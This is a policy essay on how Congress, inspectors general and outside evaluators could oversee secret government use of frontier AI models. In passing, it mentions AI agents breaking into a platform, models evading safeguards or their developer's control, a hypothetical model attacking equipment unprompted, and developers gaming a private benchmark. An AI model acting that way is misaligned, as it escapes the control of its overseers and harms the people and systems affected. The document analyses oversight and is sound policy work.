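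But the head of the department can stop such an inquiry. The defence secretary may forbid the Pentagon's inspector general to start or finish an inquiry that needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets, if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell congressional committees, and the secretary has another 30 to give them his reasons. The CIA director and the director of national intelligence have similar powers over their own inspectors general when "vital" security interests are at stake, and must give the intelligence committees their reasons within seven days.

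These powers are defensible because an auditor who asks questions during a raid could endanger it. They are also awkward to use, because explaining their use to Congress shows it where to look. An official who wanted to avoid scrutiny would probably find it easier to hand over documents slowly.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified records and interview officials, but it must ask the attorney general for a subpoena if a company will not cooperate. Its remit is a more serious limit, because Congress set it up to review what the government does to protect the country from terrorism. It could examine a model that searches intercepted messages for terrorists, but it would struggle to justify examining the NSA's tests of how well frontier models can hack.

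GAO is the best protected from the president but has the least access to intelligence. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence, agencies are to cooperate with GAO in general but keep it out of reviews of intelligence collection, analysis, counterintelligence operations and funding. GAO might be able to audit how the NSA hires AI specialists, but probably not how those specialists use a lab's model on intercepted communications.

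### Evidence that cleared review can work

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, including who called whom and for how long. Officials defended the agency's surveillance by saying it had helped disrupt dozens of terrorist plots. The PCLOB read the classified files and checked the successes officials attributed to the phone program.

In January 2014 the privacy board reported on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. It had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members also concluded that the program had no sound legal basis and should end, while the other two disagreed. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

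The board reached a very different conclusion that July about Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. It found the program valuable and its core lawful, but it worried about officials searching the messages for information on Americans. Some civil liberties groups thought the report too soft, but the two reports together are good evidence that the board judged each program on its merits. The board also got agencies to declassify facts about how Section 702 worked, so outsiders could follow its reasoning.

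The privacy board examined the phone program only after a leak, although the program had existed in some form since 2001. The board had no members for more than four of those years, from early 2008 to 2012.

Inspectors general can also investigate their superiors. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth discussed coming airstrikes in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, to which a colleague had accidentally added a journalist. The Pentagon's acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, reported in December that Hegseth had broken department policy and put the mission at risk. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. He could perhaps have tried to block the inquiry, but the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for it, and the journalist had already published the messages. A classified AI project would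 rarely get that much attention from Congress and the press.

### The dismissals of January 2025

President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. According to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*, Trump cited only "changing priorities", and eight of the 17 sued.

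Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals had broken the law, but she did not reinstate anyone. She noted that Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (Government Executive, 2025). She put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On this reasoning, a president who ignores the notice rule risks a critical court opinion and perhaps an order for back pay.

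Trump also dismissed three of the PCLOB's four members that month, all from the Democratic side. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, and the board needs a quorum of three to approve reports or formal recommendations. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Just Security he was concerned about the renewal of Section 702 in 2026 and about European data agreements that rely on the board's independent reports.

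LeBlanc and another dismissed member, the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued. The board's current statute contains no protection from dismissal, but Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his ruling that July while it considered the government's appeal. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025) records that the court later put the appeal on hold to wait for the FTC case.

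The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026. It held six to three that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, and it overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling makes LeBlanc and Felten's case much harder to win, because the Court rejected even an explicit protection against dismissal. Their best remaining argument may be that the PCLOB only investigates and advises, whereas the FTC enforces the law.

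Their appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) warned that the case could affect other agencies too. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that four days later an appeals panel considered the removal of members from two obscure boards. One of them was probably the PCLOB.

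Supporters of a broad dismissal power argue that voters hold the president responsible for the whole executive branch, so he should be able to choose who works in it. This is a serious argument for officials who impose fines or write rules, but it is less persuasive for those whose main power is to tell Congress what the president's subordinates have done, because a president who can dismiss such officials at will can discourage them from reporting it.

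Most of the offices have new leaders. The Senate confirmed Platte Moring to replace Stebbins at the Pentagon. Christopher Fox became inspector general of the intelligence community in October 2025. He had been an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence at the time, and his new job included overseeing her office. At GAO, Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head.

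By June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and his administration had held back money from the council that coordinates their work, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). In September 2025 Hegseth had announced that he would stop anonymous complaints to the Pentagon's inspector general. He wanted to protect officers from frivolous accusations, but lawmakers from both parties expected the administration's changes to discourage whistleblowers, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025).

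### How a classified complaint reaches Congress

Watchdogs often need someone inside a program to tell them where to look. An employee of an intelligence agency or its contractor can send Congress a classified complaint about an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. A disagreement about policy does not count. The process has four steps:

1. The employee submits the complaint to the inspector general of the intelligence community.
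2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.
4. If it does not, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first obtain the director's instructions on how to do so securely.

Both routes run through the director, even when the complaint is about the director.

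On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Inspector General Michael Atkinson found the complaint credible 14 days later and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire did not forward it to Congress within seven days. He had consulted the White House and the Justice Department, and Justice Department lawyers advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern because a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

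Atkinson told the committees on September 9 that a complaint existed, but not what it alleged. The House committee issued a subpoena, the story reached the press, and the committees received the complaint on September 25. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

Congress later closed the gap that the Justice Department's lawyers had used. The law now covers any "intelligence activity of the Federal Government" that concerns national security, and only the inspector general can decide whether a complaint is urgent. It is unclear whether an NSA test of a lab's model counts as an "intelligence activity", so the law could still exclude a complaint about one.

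**The complaint about Gabbard.** A second case exposed a weakness in step four. According to a letter to the director's office from Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the complainant, the complainant submitted a one-page complaint in April 2025 and added classified evidence on May 21. The complaint alleged that, for political reasons, someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime.

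On June 4 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. Five days later, after receiving new evidence, she found the first allegation not credible and still could not assess the second. Whistleblower Aid says nobody told the complainant about this later finding until February 2026.

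The complainant had asked on June 6 for instructions on contacting Congress. Johnson's office repeated the request at least monthly and got no answer. Fox finally showed the complaint to the Gang of Eight in February 2026, more than eight months after the complainant had completed it. PBS reports that he would not have considered the complaint urgent himself but respected his predecessor's decision. That counts in favour of his independence, although by then he had been in office almost four months.

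Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing. It argued that the law sets no deadline for the instructions, that the complainant had caused the difficulty by putting extremely sensitive intelligence in the complaint, and that Congress had now seen it. The complainant's lawyers dispute the second point. According to Fox, the underlying report was the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a case, and officials would ordinarily describe it to the Gang of Eight only orally. That may be why officials had to deliver the complaint by hand, but it hardly explains eight months without instructions. Gabbard told Fox that her acting general counsel had never told her she had to provide any.

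When members of the Gang of Eight asked to read the report itself, her office refused, citing executive privilege, which usually protects a president's discussions with advisers. In a letter that Sen. Mark Warner's office released in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), the senior Democrats on the two committees called this unprecedented and said that the complainant still had no instructions. They had seen only a heavily redacted complaint, so they could not judge whether its allegations were true, and the public can't either.

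The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2027 bill would require inspectors general, rather than directors, to give whistleblowers security instructions within seven days. Senator Ron Wyden welcomed this but pointed out that directors would still receive the details of complaints, which some whistleblowers fear could lead to retaliation. The committee voted nine to eight, along party lines, to reject his amendment restoring broader protections, although its earlier bills had included some of them for as long as five years.

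The fear of retaliation is understandable. In April 2026 Gabbard's office, ODNI, confirmed that it had asked the Justice Department to investigate the 2019 whistleblower and Atkinson, according to The Standing's *DNI Gabbard sends DOJ criminal referrals targeting Trump-impeachment whistleblower* (2026). The article found no direct evidence of a crime in the documents the office released. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accuses Atkinson of relying on second-hand information. That is a weak reason to prosecute someone for using a channel that Congress created, though it might be a fair criticism of an investigation. Jay Clayton replaced Gabbard in July. The committee's bill would require agencies to notify Congress when they refer current or former intelligence employees for prosecution.

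### What protects a lab's employees

An AI lab's employees have different protections depending on whom they are working for and what they report.

| Employee's situation | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared, on an intelligence agency's contract | Federal law bans retaliation for lawful reports to inspectors general or the intelligence committees | The president arranges enforcement, and she has no clear right to sue |
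| Cleared, on a Pentagon contract unrelated to intelligence | She can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general and later sue the lab | The law may not cover the "other transaction" agreements that labs have signed |
| Cleared, on a test for which the government has no contract with the lab | Mostly state law and general federal law | The contractor protections probably do not apply |
| Uncleared | The same general laws | She may not know enough to make a useful report |

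The cleared tester who thinks the model trained on intercepts is unreliable can lawfully take her evidence to the inspector general of the intelligence community, even though she cannot show it to her own head of safety. If her lab fires her for doing so, it breaks the law, but she depends on an administrative review to get her job back. Federal law also forbids officials to revoke her clearance in retaliation, but she might struggle to prove their motive because they could cite secret concerns about her reliability.

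A lab employee without a security clearance may have only vague suspicions about the lab's classified work. He can take them to an inspector general, who could find out what is happening but may have hundreds of more specific complaints to pursue. He has better options if he knows about a danger in the lab's commercial model. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who work on serious AI safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities. Securities law protects some reports of fraud. Neither law lets anyone give classified information to a state official or a reporter.

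Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would ban retaliation against people who report certain dangers or security flaws in AI to federal officials, to Congress or within their company, even if the danger breaks no existing law. An employee could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not act in time, sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. A company could not use a nondisclosure or arbitration agreement to take those rights away. Until 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements that let it threaten former employees' shares if they criticised the company.

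The bill would help most where a lab volunteers its model for government testing, because the bill's protection does not depend on a federal contract. It would also protect the uncleared colleague if he reasonably believed what he reported but turned out to be wrong. It would do less for the cleared tester, because it would not create a new channel for classified complaints, and the state secrets privilege could still defeat her lawsuit.

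## Proposals to require reports to Congress

Several proposals would make agencies or labs report routinely on their AI work, so that Congress would not have to rely on whistleblowers to notice a problem and risk reporting it. None of the main bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

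### What the proposals would require

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains the most detailed reporting duties. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes a separate bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Publications from two research organisations make broader suggestions. These are Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) and Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress.

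| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate intelligence bill, section 705 | An intelligence agency considers a "novel" use of AI | Purpose, risks, tests, safeguards and extra costs | Intelligence committees | 90 days after the bill becomes law, then every 180 days | None |
| Same bill, section 702 | The bill becomes law | AI tools that help choose lethal targets, and their autonomy | Intelligence committees | Once, within 180 days | None |
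| Same bill, section 709 | A planned export licence for AI chips or model weights, or an AI agreement with a foreign government | Risks to national security | President and intelligence committees | 90 days beforehand | The licence or agreement would apparently be unlawful |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | A company has Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more | Security practices, access to weights, incidents, worrying model behaviour | Pentagon | 72 hours for security incidents, seven days for serious flaws | At least the general laws against false statements |
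| Forethought | Any government use of AI | Logs, with automatic alerts about suspicious behaviour | Oversight bodies such as courts or committees | Not specified | Not specified |
| Center for American Progress | The government restricts a model | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | A court or Congress might lift the restriction |

The 2026 intelligence act is already law, but its AI provisions mostly concern security and purchasing. One makes agencies remove certain Chinese applications from national-security systems. None appears to require a report when a lab lends an agency an unreleased model.

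Section 705 of the 2027 bill, which would require agencies to report novel uses of AI, comes closest to giving Congress advance notice of secret AI work. A use is novel if the agency has not listed the capability in its inventory of AI uses, if the use breaks a restriction in that inventory, or if executive-branch policy defines it as high-impact. Agencies would have to describe what could go wrong and which tests they still needed to run. The reports would be classified, which is reasonable for this material.

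The reports do not have to name the lab, describe the terms of its agreement or give the legal basis for the use. Each report covers uses that an agency "is considering" for the following year, so if an agency thought of a use just after one report and started it before the next, that use might appear in neither. The section expires in October 2032.

Section 701 of the same bill would set up a three-year trial in which the NSA shares intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies. Without the NSA's permission, a company could pass this intelligence only to an intelligence agency or another eligible company, with no exception for Congress. FOIA would not cover what the companies told the government in return. Warning labs about spies is sensible, but the intelligence committees might wait about two years and nine months for the only report that the section requires.

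The bill would also end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill, Senator Ron Wyden objected that senators would no longer vet the people who advise on secret activities. Those lawyers can also influence whether an agency reports an activity.

The committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May. In July, the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version, which would write the position of chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies into law, according to Federal News Network. Congress could attach either version to the annual defence bill, as it did with the 2026 act.

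By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Earlier defence acts have required reports on AI. The 2025 act, for example, requires periodic reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to use the 2027 bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

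**Reports from the labs.** Banks and Gillibrand introduced their bill in October, and it has not passed. It would give the defence secretary 180 days to write rules for large AI contractors. The companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights, and any cases where a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

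The Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers from these reports. Most of the information is about the labs' security and their models' behaviour rather than how the Pentagon uses the models. Congress would benefit only if the Pentagon passed the information on.

Under Forethought's proposal, the government would log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. This has a big advantage over section 705, because no official would have to decide that a use was novel. Deliberately destroying the logs would also be a crime, as it already is for other federal records.

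Forethought argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people because they "think out loud" and create records as they work. They do create records, but a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acted. Contracts often forbid labs from retaining the government's data, so agencies would have to store the logs themselves. A complete record of an intelligence agency's questions would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

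**Restrictions on models.** Conner accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but he would combine it with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The override would be hard to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision alone. A binding reversal has to pass both chambers and go to the president, who would probably veto it. Congress could avoid this problem by making every restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless a new law extended it.

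Members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026, but neither has become law. Conner describes them as early attempts to address some of these issues. The effect of such a law on secret work would depend largely on whether it required officials to tell Congress when they restricted a model through a classified order.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave Congress a much stronger means of oversight than periodic reports. It established a joint committee with nine members from each chamber, of whom no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". A 1954 law extended this duty to the Defense Department and required every agency to supply any information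 the committee requested about the agency's atomic work.

The committee could also act on what it learned. It handled nuclear legislation, a power joint committees normally lack, and from 1963 it reviewed the commission's whole annual budget. It had its own specialist staff and brought in scientists from the weapons laboratories.

In late 1960 several committee members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At one base they found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with a lone young American soldier on guard. The committee sent President Kennedy a secret report in February 1961, and the next year he ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. A routine Pentagon report might never have included what the members found by visiting.

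But the committee was also one of nuclear power's strongest supporters. It backed the 1957 Price–Anderson Act, which limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. In 1965, the year Congress extended that limit, the commission chose not to publish new research suggesting that an accident could do much more damage than it had estimated in 1957. It told the committee's chairman in a letter that the damage could be greater, but the public did not see the research until 1973.

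Critics complained that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy both promoted and supervised the nuclear industry. Several of its leading members came from states with large nuclear facilities, such as New Mexico and Washington. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission to separate regulation from promotion, and in 1977 it abolished the committee.

The committee's right to information and its expert staff are worth copying, but not its near-monopoly over the subject, which left other committees little chance to correct its bias. An AI committee could easily develop a similar bias if its members came mainly from states that depend on labs or data centers.

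Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to consider creating a select committee on AI with "power and resources". One candidate, Senator Chris Van Hollen, has proposed a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). Senate Democrats had not settled on an approach in late November, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

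Hickenlooper's letter does not mention a right to classified information, and without that right a new committee could do little about secret partnerships. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate did too much of its AI work in private in 2023. A committee overseeing secret programs would have to hold many closed meetings, but it could still debate the rules for those programs in public.

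### A secret agreement under current law and two bills

Suppose that on March 1 a lab signs a classified agreement that lets 12 NSA analysts use an unreleased model for two months. Neither side pays the other. On March 20 the analysts discover that the model can take over a common type of power-station equipment. In April the NSA decides to use the model for spying, and it begins doing so on June 1.

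Under current law, the NSA would judge whether the test was a significant intelligence activity. If it decided the test was only security work, Congress might hear nothing in March. The discovery would strengthen the case for telling the intelligence committees, and they should almost certainly hear about any significant spying in June. But the law does not specifically require the NSA to name the model or mention the agreement with the lab.

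Section 705 might add little. If the previous report went to Congress on February 15, the next would be due on August 14. The test might not count as a use of AI that the agency was considering. The spying probably would have counted in April, but by August it would have been under way for ten weeks. A cautious agency would report it anyway, but a secretive one could argue that it was no longer "considering" the use.

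Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the free agreement would not make the lab a covered contractor, but a large Pentagon deal would. The lab would then have to report who could access the model's weights. If the analysts used the model through the lab's servers, they might not appear on that list. The lab would also have to report worrying behaviour, such as the model attacking real equipment without instructions, within seven days of knowing that the problem was serious. A dangerous ability that the model showed only on request might not have to be reported. The report would also go to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

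Congress would not reliably learn of the March agreement under either bill, because early access alone would not trigger a report. Congress could require notice within ten days of any agreement, paid or unpaid, that gives an agency access to an unreleased frontier model. Section 711 of the Senate intelligence bill already includes a similar notice requirement for a different problem. It bans certain models that have produced sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults, and an agency that waives the ban must tell the intelligence committees within seven days. Congress could help enforce an early-access rule by making continued access unlawful until it received the notice.

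### Objections to mandatory reports

The atomic energy committee did not keep every secret. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, one of its members, said on television that American scientists wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The committee's staff also sent a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb to the physicist John Wheeler for comment, and he lost it on a train in 1953.

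These were serious lapses, but the Soviet Union got its most valuable atomic secrets from people inside the weapons program, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A short notice that an agreement exists would also be much less useful to a spy than a weapon design. The risk is greater for section 705 reports, which would list an agency's planned uses of AI and the weaknesses it had found in them.

**Presidential authority.** When signing bills, presidents of both parties have said they will interpret reporting duties in a way that preserves their control over national-security information. This claim is strongest for an ongoing military operation and weaker for tests of a company's product, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce as well as federal spending.

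Congress could avoid part of this dispute by requiring the lab itself to send the notice. The law would have to authorise the lab to give classified facts to named committees, because otherwise its employees could be prosecuted for obeying it. A president might still object, but would have to explain why a company may not tell Congress about its own model.

Section 616 of the Senate intelligence bill would repeal some existing requirements for reports to Congress that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. Yet section 709 seems to require an assessment for every AI export licence. If the Commerce Department granted 200 licences a year, intelligence analysts would have to write almost four assessments a week, and few members of Congress would read them all.

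Forethought's alerts could be even harder to manage. If 100,000 officials each made 20 requests a day and the software flagged one in 1,000, overseers would receive 2,000 alerts a day. Forethought suggests using other AI systems to examine the records, which would help, but someone would still have to decide what those systems look for. An agency that made this decision itself could set the alerts to miss its own misconduct.

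A partisan committee can receive a report and do nothing with it, as when the majority refused to consider Wyden's amendments on secret activities. Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the 2027 bill, and both said they were concerned about the activities themselves.

A committee can also use oversight for party advantage. Hickenlooper recommends his select committee partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", and a Republican administration could cite that line to justify telling the committee as little as possible. Forethought is more hopeful and expects divided government to give Congress more reason to investigate. Both effects seem likely after Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

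Congress could require agencies to send each notice to the committee's chair and its senior minority member at the same time. Neither party could then hide a notice from the other, although the majority would still decide whether to hold a hearing.

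## Proposals for independent overseers with clearances

Agencies write their own reports to Congress, so even a strict reporting law leaves them some control over what members learn. An overseer with a clearance could examine the work directly. Inspectors general already do this, but each oversees a department rather than a technology.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. In November he made this one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei would also let the government block dangerous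 releases and training runs, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators need to work inside AI labs. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem behind the incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

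Anthropic has voluntarily begun to give independent evaluators employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced this access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

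Giving evaluators employee-like access does not by itself let them see classified work, because most employees cannot see it either. At the hypothetical lab that trained a model on intercepted messages, six uncleared evaluators could watch the commercial model being developed and learn nothing about the secret version. To examine that version, they would have to hold clearances, have a need to know and be on the compartment's access list. The lab could sponsor their firm for a facility clearance, but the intelligence agency would decide who got access to the compartment. Congress could help by legislating that evaluating a frontier model counts as a need to know.

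Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would reduce the labs' influence over them.

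Anthropic has also shown lawmakers a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and notify it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment if they found certain kinds of imminent risk. The government could block a model over risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would apparently have no duty to report an agency that was using a model to spy unlawfully on Americans. If they did report it, the report would go to the Commerce Department, which is part of the same executive branch as the agency.

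### Directors, a new board and civilian testers

Three other designs would put overseers on a lab's board, in a civilian testing agency, or in a new watchdog similar to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Nobody has settled the details, so the table shows how each might work.

| | Cleared evaluators | Cleared public-interest directors | AI oversight board | Civilian testers |
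|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | The lab, perhaps from a federal register | Shareholders or trustees | The president and Senate, or congressional leaders | The Commerce Department |
| **Access** | Models, training and staff | Contracts and company files | Agency files, and lab records by subpoena | Models that labs submit |
| **Technical skill** | High | Uneven | Depends on its staff | High |
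| **Power to stop work** | None, but they can raise an alarm | A vote, or a veto if Congress grants one | None, on the PCLOB model | None, but other agencies could act on a result |
| **Duty to publish** | Depends on their agreement | None unless Congress adds one | Regular public reports | Public findings with a secret annex |
| **Protection from dismissal** | Whatever their contract provides | Little against shareholders | Weak in the executive branch, better in the legislature | Weak |

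Congress could require any lab with large classified contracts to have two cleared directors with a duty to the public. The directors on the boards of foreign-owned defence contractors show that companies can operate under a similar arrangement, although those directors' main task is to protect secrets. Two directors on a board of nine could be outvoted, so the law could also require at least one of them to approve the largest classified contracts. But the directors could learn only what the lab knows, so they could not see the prompts that analysts enter on a classified network if the lab itself has no access to them.

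A board modelled on the PCLOB could examine the agency's side as well. Its remit would have to extend beyond counterterrorism to every classified test, use or restriction of a frontier model. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, Congress probably cannot protect the board's members from dismissal if the board sits in the executive branch and can halt programs. Congress could place it in the legislative branch instead, but in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A legislative board could therefore investigate and publish but could not order the NSA to stop using a model, a power that only courts combine with secure tenure.

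Forethought proposes increasing GAO's capacity to audit national-security AI, which would avoid the delay of setting up a new body. Congress would also have to give GAO much better access to intelligence work.

Samuel Hammond makes a narrower proposal for civilian-led reviews with a confidential annex. He would base them at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, because a civilian standards body is used to working openly and foreign customers may distrust a model approved by a spy agency. The NSA would keep a private benchmark, which he calls "NSAbench", and run a portal where anyone could submit a model for testing.

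The private benchmark would keep the questions secret without hiding the results, but it has some practical problems. If the NSA sent its questions to a model on the lab's servers, the lab might be able to read them. If the NSA ran its own copy, it would hold another set of weights that someone could steal. A developer could also submit 50 slightly different versions and learn which changes lowered the score, so the NSA would need to limit submissions. And a benchmark measures what a model can do, so it would not show how an agency uses the model.

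A civilian agency is not necessarily independent either. The centre, apparently now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Hammond's plan would need a law that protected the centre's budget and required it to publish.

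### The surveillance court's outside advocates

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret intelligence surveillance. Its judges used to hear almost entirely from the government. Since 2015, federal law has required the court's leaders to choose at least five outside advocates, known as amici curiae, who are eligible for clearances. They can include technical experts as well as lawyers. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant legal question, unless the judge finds it inappropriate. The advocate can see the government's application and other material the judge considers relevant, but cannot start an inquiry or appeal.

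In 2015 an advocate argued for tighter limits on the FBI's freedom to search messages collected under Section 702, the law on foreigners' communications, for evidence of ordinary crimes. The judge disagreed, and her role ended there. In 2018, after Congress required the FBI to keep records of its searches for Americans, advocates argued that the bureau's procedures were inadequate, and Judge James Boasberg agreed. An appeals court upheld him on the record-keeping in 2019. The FBI then began recording which searches concerned Americans, and its staff had to write down a reason before reading the results of those searches.

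One well-informed opponent can change how an agency works, but the court handles hundreds of applications a year, and advocates take part in only a few. None took part when the FBI obtained four surveillance orders against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. A rule that brings in advocates for new legal questions will often miss factual mistakes like these. If an AI model wrongly linked someone to a terrorist group, the court might see nothing legally new in the application. The Senate voted 77 to 19 in 2020 to give the advocates a larger role and more access, but the bill never became law.

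### Britain and Canada

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can stop surveillance before it begins. The prime minister appoints a current or former senior judge to the post for a renewable three-year term, on the recommendation of senior judicial figures. Removal requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except in cases such as a criminal conviction. A minister signs the most intrusive warrants, and the commissioner or another judge must then approve them. Urgent warrants can take effect before this approval, but a judge reviews them within days. The office considers thousands of applications a year, inspects more than 600 public bodies and has an expert panel to advise it on technology.

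In 2019 the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, concluded that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully handled data obtained under warrants. He said the service was in effect in "special measures", demanded more proof before approving its warrants and sent inspectors to check its fixes. MI5 changed its systems, but Fulford had learned of the problem only when MI5 told him that year, and a tribunal later found that serious failings went back to late 2014. Judges had relied partly on incorrect assurances when approving warrants. An overseer who approved secret uses of AI in advance would likewise need inspectors to check what happened afterwards.

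Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, created in 2019, has broader access but cannot stop the activities it reviews. It can review national-security work in any federal department and read almost any document, including legal advice, except most cabinet secrets. The government appoints its members for up to five years after consulting party leaders, and can remove them only for cause. The agency typically completes roughly ten reviews a year. It has begun examining how Canadian security bodies use and govern AI.

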